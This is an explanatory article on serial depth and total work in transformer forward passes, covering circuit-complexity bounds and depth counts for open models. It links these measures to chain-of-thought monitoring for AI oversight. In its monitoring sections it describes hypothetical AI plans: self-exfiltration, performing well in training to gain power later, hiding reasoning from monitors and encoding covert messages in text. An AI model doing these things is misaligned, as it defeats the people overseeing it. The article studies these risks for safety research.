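# Serial depth and total parallel work in one transformer forward pass

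## Serial depth and total work as two measures of a computation

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current large language models. It reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. A forward pass is a single run from the input to that prediction, and its computation can be measured by serial depth and total work. Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. Total work is the number of all operations, including those that run at the same time. A forward pass has far less serial depth than total work, because the input goes through a fixed number of layers and each layer performs a very large number of multiplications and additions in parallel.

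The difference between serial depth and total work matters to researchers who want to explain what a language model does, or to predict its output without running it. Whether a calculation with few successive steps is easy to follow depends on what "easy" means. The theory of parallel computing, which is decades older than the transformer, provides the tools for distinguishing the possible meanings.

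### Circuits, gates and the sum of eight numbers

Theorists represent a calculation as a circuit, a diagram without loops in which each node, or gate, performs one simple operation and passes the result along wires to other gates. In *Parallel Algorithms*, Blelloch and Maggs define a circuit's work as its number of nodes (complexity theorists also call this its size) and its depth as the number of nodes on the longest path from an input to an output. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a procedure that handles inputs of any length needs a family of circuits, one for each length. Researchers who study the internals of trained networks also use "circuit" to mean a subset of a network's components that carries out one behaviour. The term "model circuit" distinguishes this second meaning.

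A clerk who adds eight numbers by keeping a running total performs seven additions one after another, so the work and the depth are both seven. Four clerks can instead add the numbers in pairs. Two of the clerks then add the four resulting sums in pairs, and one clerk adds the last two. This still takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 additions, but they form only three levels, so the depth is three. For n numbers, where n is a power of two, this tree of additions needs n − 1 additions and log₂ n levels. The width of a circuit is the number of values it computes in parallel at one level, here four at the widest point. Blelloch and Maggs call the ratio of work to depth the parallelism of the procedure, which is 7/3 in this case.

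The regrouping is possible because addition is associative, so moving the brackets does not change the sum. A talk on parallel programming from Sun Microsystems (2009) applies this to a four-line program that adds a million numbers to a counter, one at a time. The program has a depth of a million as written, but regrouping the additions as a tree reduces the depth to 20. The depth of a written procedure is therefore only an upper limit on the depth the problem requires.

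The same talk extends the trick to loops that do something other than add. One can treat each pass through a loop as a function from the program's old state to its new state, and combine these functions in pairs just as one combines numbers. For the counter, "add 5" followed by "add 9" is "add 14". In general, the trick requires a compact way of writing down the combined functions. If the state has ten possible values, a table with ten rows is enough. If the state consists of 100 bits and the functions have no convenient structure, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, and the loop's depth can't be reduced in practice.

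### Brent's bound

Suppose a machine has p processors and each performs one operation per time step. In 1974 Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, proved a bound on the running time that textbooks now usually state in this form, with W for work and D for depth:

time on p processors ≤ W/p + D

Zadeh and Santucci (2017) prove the bound level by level in *CME 323*, written for a Stanford course. The m operations in a level don't depend on each other, so p processors can finish them in m/p steps, rounded up. Rounding up adds at most one step per level, so the total over all D levels is at most W/p + D. Brent's own bound is slightly tighter, at D + (W − D)/p. With two processors, the eight-number example takes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 steps, while Brent's bound is 5 and the simpler bound is 6.5.

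No schedule can finish in fewer than W/p steps, because p processors complete at most p operations per step, or in fewer than D steps, because the operations in the longest chain must run one after another. *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* (Blelloch and Dhulipala, 2018) shows that the running time is at least the larger of W/p and D and at most their sum. The sum is never more than twice the larger term, so W/p and D determine a given procedure's running time to within a factor of two.

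With unlimited processors the first term vanishes and depth alone determines the wait. With one processor the time is simply W. Zadeh and Santucci are blunt about the first case. Nobody owns infinitely many processors, and depth is useful to them mainly as a measure of how far a real machine falls short of sharing the work perfectly. Blelloch and Maggs regard work as the more important measure of cost in general, and their argument is about money: the price of a computer rises roughly with its number of processors, and the price of using it rises with the time, so the bill is roughly processors multiplied by time, which is the work. (Brent's model leaves out the time for fetching data and moving it between processors, which on real hardware can be considerable.)

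Two procedures at opposite extremes show how far depth and work can diverge. The counter performs its million updates in the order written. The other procedure compares every pair among a million items to find out whether any two are equal. It makes 499,999,500,000 comparisons, none of which depends on any other, and then merges the results into one yes or no through a tree of 39 levels.

| Procedure | Work | Depth | Steps on one processor | Steps on a million processors |
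|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter, one update at a time | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| The same total, added as a tree | about 1 million | 20 | about 1 million | 20 |
| Comparing every pair | about 1 trillion | 40 | about 1 trillion | about 1 million |

The pairwise comparison is 25,000 times shallower than the counter but takes a million times as much work. The effort needed to reproduce a network's output by redoing its arithmetic depends on the total work, and a small depth does not reduce it.

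Doing more total work can also reduce depth. The usual way to find a name in a sorted list of a million is to halve the list 20 times, with one comparison each time. Blelloch and Dhulipala describe an alternative that cuts the list into many blocks at once. With a thousand blocks, the search takes only two rounds, but each round needs about a thousand comparisons. The extreme case is a lookup table, which stores the right answer for every possible input. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that such a table gives any function of n inputs a circuit of depth about n, but the circuit's size grows exponentially with n. A statement about depth can therefore be almost uninformative without a limit on size. They define a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function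 and whose size is at most polynomial in the number of the network's parameters, the numbers that training sets.

### One forward pass in these terms

The number of layers in a network is an ambiguous measure of its depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask, for instance, whether a step that merely rescales the numbers should count as a layer. They resolve the ambiguity by fixing the permitted gates. A gate may combine two numbers (by addition, multiplication, maximum or minimum) or apply a reasonably smooth function to a single number, and each gate adds one to the depth. A sum of n terms then takes log₂ n levels, rounded up.

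Their worked example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products, and the hidden units then replace a negative result with zero. The first hidden layer has only one input, so it needs no addition and contributes 2 to the depth. The second contributes 4 (one level of products, two of addition, and one for replacing negatives with zero) and the output contributes 3, for a total depth of 9. The work, counted with the same gates, is 47. Widening the hidden layers from four units to 1,024 raises the depth from 9 to 25 and the work from 47 to about 2.1 million. Large language models are wide, which adds far more to their work than to their depth.

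A transformer arranges the same operations more elaborately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the pass in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. Each token position then has its own running total, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its result back in, so at any point the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written. The layers communicate through the stream, which does no processing itself.

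The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. Attention moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, multiplying query and key entry by entry and adding up the products. A function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses the weights to average the values, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the residual stream. Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. The feed-forward layer processes each position separately. It resembles the small network above, typically with four times as many units as the residual stream has dimensions. After the last pair of layers, an unembedding converts the vector at the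 final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Attention has the same work and depth as the pairwise comparison in the table. When a pass processes a whole text of 1,000 tokens, each head computes 500,500 scores, none of which depends on another. In practice, the programs that run language models cache the keys and values of earlier tokens, which works because a position's results don't depend on later tokens. With the cache, the pass for one more token computes about 1,000 scores per head instead of half a million, but the new token still goes through the same number of layers.

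Within a pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Layer 6 at a given position can use layer 5's results from that position and earlier ones, but layer 3 cannot use them because it has already run at every position. As *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) puts it, information can take at most L steps in one pass through a transformer with L layers. A recurrent network, an older design in which a layer also passes its state from each token to the next, has no such limit because the number of steps grows with the length of the text.

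A model can get around this limit by writing tokens. Each token it produces joins the input and is embedded at the start of the next pass, so a result from the last layer can reach the first. A model that writes out intermediate steps before its answer, a practice known as chain of thought, therefore gains serial depth with each token. But a token carries little information, at most about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 150,000, while the residual stream at a single position holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Because people can read tokens, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that does not pass through a readable step such as a written token. For an ordinary transformer, this is the depth of one pass, for which they calculate upper bounds of between 4,490 and 11,662 levels in Google's Gemma 3 models.

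Complexity theorists ask, more coarsely, what circuits can compute if their depth stays constant as the input grows and their size grows at most polynomially, that is, no faster than some fixed power of the input length. AC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. These circuits can add two binary numbers, but they cannot tell whether more than half of their input bits are ones. TC0 also allows majority gates, which test this in one step, so its circuits can count, sort and multiply. TC0 is the usual upper bound on what a single forward pass can compute, given certain assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic.

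A constant depth could be three or ten thousand, so knowing that depth is constant gives little information about any particular network. Whether depth is constant also depends on the choice of gates. Adding up numbers from every position takes more levels of two-input gates as the text gets longer, but only a fixed number of levels if a gate can take all its inputs at once. It can therefore be correct to say both that a transformer's depth is constant and that it grows with the logarithm of the text length.

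### Five meanings of "simple"

People may mean quite different things when they call a shallow computation simple. For example, a network might take 100 yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer.

They may mean that a single output takes little work to obtain. Running the network takes its full work, so the question is whether another method can produce the same answer with much less. To *simulate* a network is to obtain its output, or a stated statistic of its outputs, by any method. A simulation is *efficient* if it takes much less work than running the network.

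Computing a statistic over many inputs, such as the share of all 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs for which the network outputs yes, is a different problem from evaluating the network on one input. Sometimes the statistic takes almost no computation. For example, the average number of heads in eight fair coin tosses is four, which can be known without tossing coins or adding up results. A random sample of 10,000 inputs will usually give the share of yes outputs to within a percentage point. But sampling may not help determine whether any input at all produces a yes, and a small depth does not solve that problem. A formula with just two levels, an AND of many ORs, takes very little time to evaluate on one input, yet no known method for deciding whether any input makes it true is always substantially faster than trying every input.

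"Simple" can also mean having a short description, and depth is a poor guide to description length. The million-step counter fits into four lines of code, while the lookup table for an arbitrary function of 100 inputs is shallow and has 2¹⁰⁰ rows. An explanation of a network is a description that is shorter than the network, accounts for its behaviour and holds up when checked. Anyone with access to the model can record every intermediate value in a forward pass, but that record does not meet this standard. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly caution about their own measure that a single node in a circuit is a snapshot of part of the computation's state, and that even a readable node is far from an explanation of the algorithm.

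Finding the shallowest circuit for a given network is probably intractable, according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so they use upper bounds from circuits they can construct. Even a small computation can have a shallower circuit than the obvious one. Multiplying six inputs by six weights, adding the products, and then adding a constant takes five levels if done in that order. Including the constant as a seventh term in the sum reduces this to four, because a three-level tree of additions has room for eight terms. This saving is easy to spot, but in a network with billions of parameters, we can't tell how many others remain or how large they are.

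Finally, it can be hard to check that a short description matches the network on every input. For the regrouped sum, one line of algebra proves it. Without such a proof, a complete test of the 100-input network takes about 10³⁰ comparisons. Testing a sample of a million inputs would reveal a description that fails on one input in a thousand, but would most likely miss one that fails on one in a billion.

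## How deep and how large one forward pass is in current models

The published dimensions of Gemma 3 1B, a small language model that Google released in 2025, are enough to estimate its depth and work. It has 26 blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The residual stream is 1,152 numbers wide, and each feed-forward layer has 6,912 units. Each attention layer has four heads, whose queries, keys and values are 256 numbers long. Its input can be up to 32,768 tokens long. Attention covers only the latest 512 tokens in 22 of the blocks and the whole text in the other four.

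### Two bounds on the depth of Gemma 3 1B

Brown-Cohen and colleagues counted the levels by hand, with the same two-input gates that gave their small network a depth of 9. Multiplying the residual stream by a matrix therefore takes 12 levels, one for the products and 11 for adding up 1,152 of them. Normalisation, which divides a vector by its typical size (the square root of the mean of its squared entries) to keep the numbers in a manageable range, takes 17. The longest path through a block includes four normalisations, plus a shorter version for the queries and keys. A windowed block has 169 levels, and a block with full attention has 181 at the maximum text length. The embedding and the output add 48, so the total for 22 windowed blocks and 4 full-attention blocks is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

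Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, get 1,954 levels for the same model. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. Gemma's internal values have 16 bits, so two fit on one wire and one gate can add four. One gate can also multiply two values by their weights and add the products, because the weights are constants.

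They also rearrange the normalisations. Dividing every entry of a vector by the same number before a matrix multiplication gives the same result as dividing afterwards. The circuit can therefore compute the divisor during the multiplication and divide at the end, which takes a few levels instead of 17.

Regrouping the two published breakdowns for a windowed block shows where the difference arises:

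| Operations in a windowed block | Levels, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | Levels, Sheffield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying by weight matrices | 50 | 43 |
| Comparing queries with keys | 9 | 9 |
| Averaging the values | 10 | 10 |
| Normalising, rescaling and adding to the residual stream | 96 | 9 |
| Encoding positions; feed-forward nonlinearity | 4 | 2 |
| Whole block | 169 | 73 |

Normalising and rescaling account for 87 of the 96 levels between the two totals. Most of that saving comes from ordinary algebra that would also work with the more restricted gates. The two bounds therefore differ mainly because Sheffield and colleagues found a shallower circuit, and only slightly because they changed the definition. Their total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. The 32 includes choosing the highest-scoring token, which the count of 4,490 leaves out.

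For a standard transformer, they give an approximation:

depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of blocks, d the width of the residual stream, S the length of the text, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, about 1% above the detailed count. The agreement is partly luck, because the formula is for a model with full attention in every block and feed-forward layers four times as wide as the residual stream, whereas most of Gemma's blocks use windowed attention and its feed-forward layers are six times as wide. Setting S to 512 for the 22 windowed blocks lowers the result to 1,844, about 6% below the detailed count.

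Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that reads a network's code and adds up the levels, and it gives a third figure, 5,728. The program takes a few seconds, compared with several hours for a careful hand count, but it misses many shortcuts. All three figures are upper bounds on the same quantity, and the largest is nearly three times the smallest, so a single depth figure means little without its counting method. For models whose design is secret, Sheffield and colleagues recommend stating depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with the same method and the same amount of optimisation for both.

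### How depth grows with model size

Serial depth grows in proportion to the number of blocks, but only logarithmically with their width. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters as the 1B model, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the larger model's depth at 11,662, only 2.6 times that of the smaller one. Most of the increase comes from having 62 blocks instead of 26.

Sheffield and colleagues find a similar pattern across open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download. Depth has grown roughly as the fourth root of the number of active parameters (their fitted exponent is 0.26), so a model twice as deep would have about 16 times as many active parameters. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Mixture-of-experts models have fewer active parameters than total parameters because they contain many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts,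 and run only a few of them per token.

They also estimate how fast depth would grow if current trends continued. Under a common rule for efficient training, parameters grow as the square root of training compute, which would make depth grow as the eighth root of compute. Training compute for leading models has risen about fivefold per year, so depth would rise by about 22% per year and double every three to four years. They allow that developers may find it worthwhile to add depth somewhat faster.

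By their count, no open model that reasons in written text has a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that.

Mixture-of-experts models may be shallower than ordinary models of similar active size. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program gave a depth of 4,096 for a test design with 91 billion parameters, 11.4 billion of them active, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But a good part of that difference comes from the number of blocks, since the test design had 28 and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

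### Operations per level

A forward pass of Gemma 3 1B performs far more operations than it has sequential steps. Each feed-forward layer has three matrices of 1,152 by 6,912 weights, or 621 million weights across the model's 26 blocks. The attention matrices bring the total to about 0.7 billion. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a pass over 32,768 tokens performs about 4.6 × 10¹³ operations with these weights.

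Attention between tokens adds about 1.0 × 10¹³ operations. Comparing a query with a key takes about 512 operations, and adding the corresponding value into the average takes another 512. With four heads, each pair of tokens takes 4,096 operations per block. A block with full attention has 537 million pairs, and a windowed block has under 17 million. The four full blocks therefore perform 8.8 × 10¹² operations and the 22 windowed ones 1.5 × 10¹². Scoring the vocabulary at the last position adds less than a billion operations, which is negligible here.

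The whole pass therefore takes about 5.6 × 10¹³ operations. When the model adds one token to a text of that length and reuses cached keys and values, it performs about 2.6 × 10⁹ operations. The depth is the same in both cases.

| Pass through Gemma 3 1B | Operations | Per level, at depth 4,490 | Per level, at depth 1,954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32,768 tokens | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 12 billion | 29 billion |
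| One token, with a cache | 2.6 × 10⁹ | 580,000 | 1.3 million |

The amount of work per level varies widely around these averages. When a feed-forward layer processes the whole text, its first level computes about 520 billion products. The following levels add these products together, halving the number of values each time, and the last level performs about 450 million additions.

A clerk performing one operation per second would need about 82 years for the single cached token and 1.8 million years for the whole text. With unlimited clerks and no time lost passing results between them, either job would take about 75 minutes.

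Larger models do more work per level of depth. Gemma 3 27B performs about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ operations with its weights over a full text of 128,000 tokens, or about 560 billion per level, excluding attention between tokens. The work per token with the weights is proportional to the number of active parameters. If depth grows as the fourth root of that number, a model with 16 times the active parameters does eight times as much work per level. Suppose a large open-weight model has 50 billion active parameters and a depth of 17,000, the highest that Sheffield and colleagues allow for any current open model. Each new token would still take 100 billion operations with the weights, or about 6 million per level.

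### A long chain with very little work

Depth can also be large where very little computation happens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 61 layers, and each layer runs the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm twice. The algorithm alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table of numbers until every row and column has the right sum. Each rescaling depends on the result of the previous one. Sheffield and colleagues count about 100 levels for each run, so the algorithm adds about 100 × 2 × 61 = 12,200 levels to the model's depth.

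Each run works on only 16 numbers and has no learned parameters. Even if all 16 numbers changed at every level, the 12,200 levels would involve fewer than 200,000 operations per token. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what the much smaller Gemma 3 1B does for one cached token. Sheffield and colleagues don't think dangerous hidden reasoning could happen in such a procedure, and they treat the high count as a flaw in their definition. They report that the longest path becomes 25% shorter when they ignore these operations. Removing 12,200 levels from the original path, which has at most 17,000, would leave fewer than 5,000, so the new longest path must be a different one.

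They discuss several remedies. A developer could ask for an exception and disclose how few operations and learned parameters the long chain uses. Larger gates, with 256-bit inputs, could perform a whole run in one step. But the definition would then have to treat the weights as inputs, because if they stayed built into the gates, as they are now, a single gate could also compute entire learned parts of a network. This remedy would still fail for a larger table. They would prefer a measure, not yet worked out, that weights each path by the amount of computation along it.

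Kimi-K3, another open-weight model, is a less clear case. Its attention layers keep a running summary of earlier tokens, which makes the model deeper than a standard transformer of the same size. Unlike the rescaling in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, these layers are a substantial part of the model. Sheffield and colleagues find the extra depth somewhat concerning, though probably less so than the same depth from additional layers.

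### Recurrence and readable steps

These differences are small compared with the effect of letting a model carry hidden values from one step to the next. A looped transformer runs its layers several times before producing a token, and k loops through the whole network multiply the depth by k. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, feeds the model's final hidden vector back into the first layer instead of choosing a token. A thousand such steps have a thousand times the depth of one pass, because the model produces no readable output between them.

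The depth depends on which steps count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a step as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images. The developer must also not have added outputs without such an origin, or modified the model to use the outputs as a different kind of data. Some methods feed a weighted mixture of several possible tokens back into the model. The mixture is opaque under these criteria, so every step adds to the depth, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider it readable. For a long chain of such steps, this disagreement changes the depth by a factor of thousands.

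Text can count as readable in this sense even if no one can understand it. If a model's written reasoning becomes gibberish during ordinary training, the model's depth stays the same under the criteria of Sheffield and colleagues. They accept this because it lets a company determine the depth from the planned design, before training starts.

### The maximum number of opaque operations

Sheffield and colleagues propose a second measure, close to total work. They define an opaque system as one or more models that interact without readable tokens in between, and count the largest number of operations that any such system performs.

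An ordinary transformer and a deeply recurrent one perform about the same number of operations within one opaque system. An ordinary model's attention reads keys and values from every earlier position directly, without a written token in between, so all the operations that produced them belong to the same opaque system. In Gemma 3 1B, that system performs up to 5.6 × 10¹³ operations. If the same model instead passed its final hidden vector from each position to the next, the number of operations would hardly change, but the passes would form a single chain of roughly 32,768 passes × 1,954 levels each, or 64 million levels.

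The second measure, the number of opaque operations, is meant to detect changes that depth could miss. If many models exchanged hidden vectors instead of text, the number of opaque operations would grow with the number of models, but the serial chain wouldn't necessarily get longer, because the models could work side by side. Among ordinary transformers, the second measure rises in proportion to the computation each model performs, so it grows much faster than depth. Accounting for all the arithmetic behind a prediction takes no less work for an ordinary transformer than for a recurrent one of the same size.

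### The argument for monitoring the chain of thought

Researchers measure depth chiefly because of an argument about oversight. Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the argument from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) and quote its central idea as "thinking out loud is necessary for hard tasks". In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak derives this idea from the fact that an upper layer's results can reach a lower layer only through written tokens. Part of any sufficiently complicated computation must therefore appear in the chain of thought, where a person or another program can monitor it.

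Brown-Cohen and colleagues count at most 4,490 levels between one token and the next in Gemma 3 1B. If the model writes 1,000 tokens before its answer, the passes together can form a chain of up to about 4.5 million levels.

Sheffield and colleagues apply the argument to harmful plans, such as an AI system setting up an unauthorised copy of itself inside a company or performing well in training to gain power later. They expect such plans to require developing a strategy and revising it repeatedly. A model with little capacity for hidden serial reasoning would have to do this in its chain of thought. A model with more capacity might still write its plans down, but it could stop, because training often puts some pressure on models not to express bad intentions.

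The argument assumes that dangerous tasks require deep serial computation. Complexity theorists have shown, in some cases under unproven conjectures, that certain computations need more depth than a small circuit has, but nobody has shown this for planning an act of sabotage. Sheffield and colleagues say they hope the assumption holds for many dangerous actions, and they acknowledge that models can do some harmful things without much hidden serial reasoning.

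The text must also mean what it appears to mean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which language models that needed a chain of thought to perform well struggled to hide their reasoning from a monitor. But they note that a transformer can in theory encode hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and they expect that a model trained enough to do this would succeed.

A single pass can still be complex. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose depth because it measures the serial computation a function requires "while allowing vast parallel reasoning". They rank six kinds of intermediate step roughly from most to least interpretable, with the internal values of an ordinary transformer last. They argue that a pass has too few successive steps for certain kinds of reasoning, and this argument would hold even if nobody could explain what happens within those steps.

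### OpenAI's statement about GPT-6 Astra

The argument became a public issue in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026), following a report in The Information, wrote that the model used "recurrent depth", a method that leaves part of its reasoning outside natural language. Within hours, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4" (quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*).

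If the figure is right, it rules out a model that carries hidden values through thousands of successive steps, but it is less informative about smaller changes. The quoted passage doesn't give the number of levels in either model or the counting method, which matters because the two hand counts for Gemma 3 1B differ by a factor of 2.3. GPT-4 also dates from 2023. Sheffield and colleagues think it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. In that case, Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. The researchers estimate from the trend that depth ordinarily takes more than three years to double.

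Monitoring became harder with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Researchers disagree about why. According to Gizmodo, Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributes the decline to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) lists several causes, including that models have become much smarter even without verbalised reasoning, an ability that other researchers have tested directly. Sheffield and colleagues consider the cause unclear and think greater depth may have contributed significantly.

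Public evidence can't settle this, because OpenAI has not published a count. If Korbak is right, a model can become harder to monitor with little or no increase in depth, and a limit on depth would not prevent that. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues developed their measure, wants AI companies to report regularly how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, and wants outsiders to verify those reports. Researchers could then compare changes in depth from one model to the next with changes in how well monitoring works.

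## What a depth bound provably rules out, and how much it leaves possible

The case for monitoring a model's chain of thought depends on some tasks needing more successive steps than one forward pass has. To find such tasks, complexity theorists treat the pass as a circuit and let the input grow while the number of layers stays fixed. Their results show that one pass can't do certain tasks when the input is long enough, though most of these results depend on unproven conjectures. The results put hardly any limit on the total work a pass can do.

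### Why a forward pass is in TC0

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can simulate a transformer's forward pass over an input of n tokens. A threshold gate tests whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are ones, and the class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC0. The proof assumes that the number of layers does not grow with n, and that the vector at each position and every intermediate result each have at most c log₂ n bits for some constant c. This is enough for a position to record its own place in the text and point to a few others, but not to store the whole text.

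The limit on bits makes each step inside a layer easy for a shallow circuit. A string of c log₂ n bits has only nᶜ possible values, so a table with nᶜ rows can hold any function of it. A circuit implements the table in three levels: NOT gates, one AND gate for each row, and one OR gate for each output bit. An attention head needs one table to score a pair of positions and another to multiply a value by its normalised score. The feed-forward step needs a third. The head must also add up the scores and then the weighted values across all positions, and threshold circuits can add n numbers in a constant number of levels. If one such sum takes s levels, a transformer with L layers takes

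depth = 3 + (9 + 2s)L

where the first 3 levels compute the embedding. Nothing in the formula depends on n.

The tables keep the proof short, but they would be impractically large for a real model. At each position, the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B holds 1,152 numbers of 16 bits, or 18,432 bits in total. A table for one function of those bits has 2¹⁸⁴³² rows, which is about n¹²²⁹ at the model's maximum text length of n = 2¹⁵ tokens. This still counts as polynomial because the exponent does not change with n. Doing the arithmetic directly gives a far smaller circuit. Multiplication, division and the addition of many numbers are all in TC0, and a layer is a fixed sequence of such operations.

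Merrill and Sabharwal see this as a tradeoff between parallelism and power. Developers can train transformers at a massive scale because many processors can share the work, and the same property keeps the depth constant. They speculate that any architecture equally easy to parallelise has similar limits. They also suggest that the restriction might instead help models learn by narrowing what they can represent, though they have no evidence for this.

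The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, so for any particular input length, it does not rule out that a transformer can solve a hard problem. It also stops applying once the model takes its own output as input.

### Rounding and fixed precision

The proof adds floating-point numbers by converting them to long integers, adding those exactly and rounding once at the end. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that real hardware rounds after every addition, so regrouping a sum can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the fours first gives 1,010. Li and colleagues prove the TC0 bound under step-by-step rounding for fixed-point numbers, but leave open whether it holds for floating-point numbers whose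 length grows with log n.

When the number of bits stays constant, as it does in any actual model, the pass is provably in AC0, which is a stricter bound. A running total with a fixed number of bits has a fixed number of possible values, so adding up a list is like operating a machine with finitely many states. Adding the same number to two totals and rounding the results also never puts the larger total below the smaller one. A machine that preserves order in this way cannot alternate between states as an odd–even counter does, and AC0 circuits can simulate every machine without such cycles. In the three-digit format, a count by ones gets stuck at 1,000.

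A fixed-precision transformer therefore cannot tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones, however wide its vectors are. The proof does not depend on any conjecture. It uses a theorem by Håstad, which *Ceiling of a Task* applies to transformers, showing that AC0 circuits do barely better than chance at this task on long random strings. At current text lengths, the assumption that precision grows logarithmically with length is arguably a better description, since 16 bits are enough to number 65,536 positions.

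### Multiplying in the group A5

Parity is easy for TC0 because threshold gates can count. A task outside TC0 must remain hard even with gates that count, and the standard candidate is tracking a series of rearrangements. Suppose five cups stand in a row and a list of n instructions says how to rearrange them. The task is to work out where every cup ends up. Of the 120 ways to rearrange five cups, 60 amount to an even number of swaps, and these form the group A5. If every instruction is one of these 60, following the list means multiplying n elements of A5.

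The order of the instructions matters. Let instruction a move the cups in places 1, 2 and 3 to places 2, 3 and 1, and let b move those in places 3, 4 and 5 to places 4, 5 and 3. The cup that starts in place 2 ends in place 4 after a and then b, but in place 3 after b and then a. So knowing how often each instruction occurs is not enough to work out where the cups end up. Counts are enough for adding numbers on a 60-hour clock (the group Z60), where order doesn't matter, and a threshold circuit can do that counting.

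Multiplication in A5 is still associative, so a tree of pairwise products works, as it does for sums. With 100,000 instructions, the tree has 17 rounds. But each doubling of n adds another round, and a TC0 circuit must keep the same depth for every n.

The tree places the task in NC1, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in depth proportional to log n when each AND or OR gate has only two inputs. NC1 contains all of TC0. In the 1980s Barrington proved that the A5 product is as hard as any problem in NC1. For every problem in the class, a very simple circuit translates each input into a list of rearrangements whose product gives the answer. So if constant-depth threshold circuits could compute the A5 product, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

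Theorists widely conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, but nobody has proved it. The claim that a transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision cannot track five cups through arbitrarily long lists depends on this conjecture. For fixed precision the claim is certain, because parity is in NC1 but not in AC0.

### The ceiling of a task

Even if TC0 and NC1 differ, a shallow circuit might get only one A5 product in a trillion wrong. *Ceiling of a Task* therefore defines a task's ceiling in terms of accuracy. For a fixed depth d and size nˢ, the ceiling is the highest accuracy that any threshold circuit within these limits, with access to random bits, can reach on inputs from a given distribution. Without the size limit, a lookup table would raise every ceiling to 100%. A task is maximally serial if, for every d and s, its ceiling falls to the level of guessing as n grows.

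A guess at the product of random A5 elements is right one time in 60. The proof that no shallow circuit does noticeably better replaces each element gᵢ of a list g₁, …, gₙ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h₀, …, hₙ are random elements of A5. Neighbouring h's cancel in the product, so the original product is easy to recover from the new one. The new list is completely random, so a circuit that beat guessing even slightly on random lists could be used to solve any list, by running it on many randomized versions of that list and comparing the results.

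The hardness assumption here is slightly stronger than the usual conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ. That conjecture implies that each TC0 circuit family fails at infinitely many input lengths, while the paper assumes that each family fails at every sufficiently large length.

Its necessity theorem covers cases where a model's chain of thought is replaced with filler, a restatement of the question, or anything else that a shallow procedure can compute from the question alone. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained, because producing the replacement and the answer takes a constant number of passes, and a constant number of shallow circuits in a row is still a shallow circuit.

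The experiments agree with the theorem, though some are weak tests of it. Four-layer transformers learned to multiply up to 128 elements of A5 without error by writing the running product after each element. When filler replaced the running products, their accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about chance. But accuracy also dropped to chance on Z60, where the ceiling is 100%. A model that has only learned to read the answer from its running products will fail without them, whether or not the task needs depth.

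Models trained to answer without a chain are better evidence. During training, they received the correct running product at every position. On A5, they could compute the product of about 8 elements with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. On Z60, they kept full accuracy at 128 elements.

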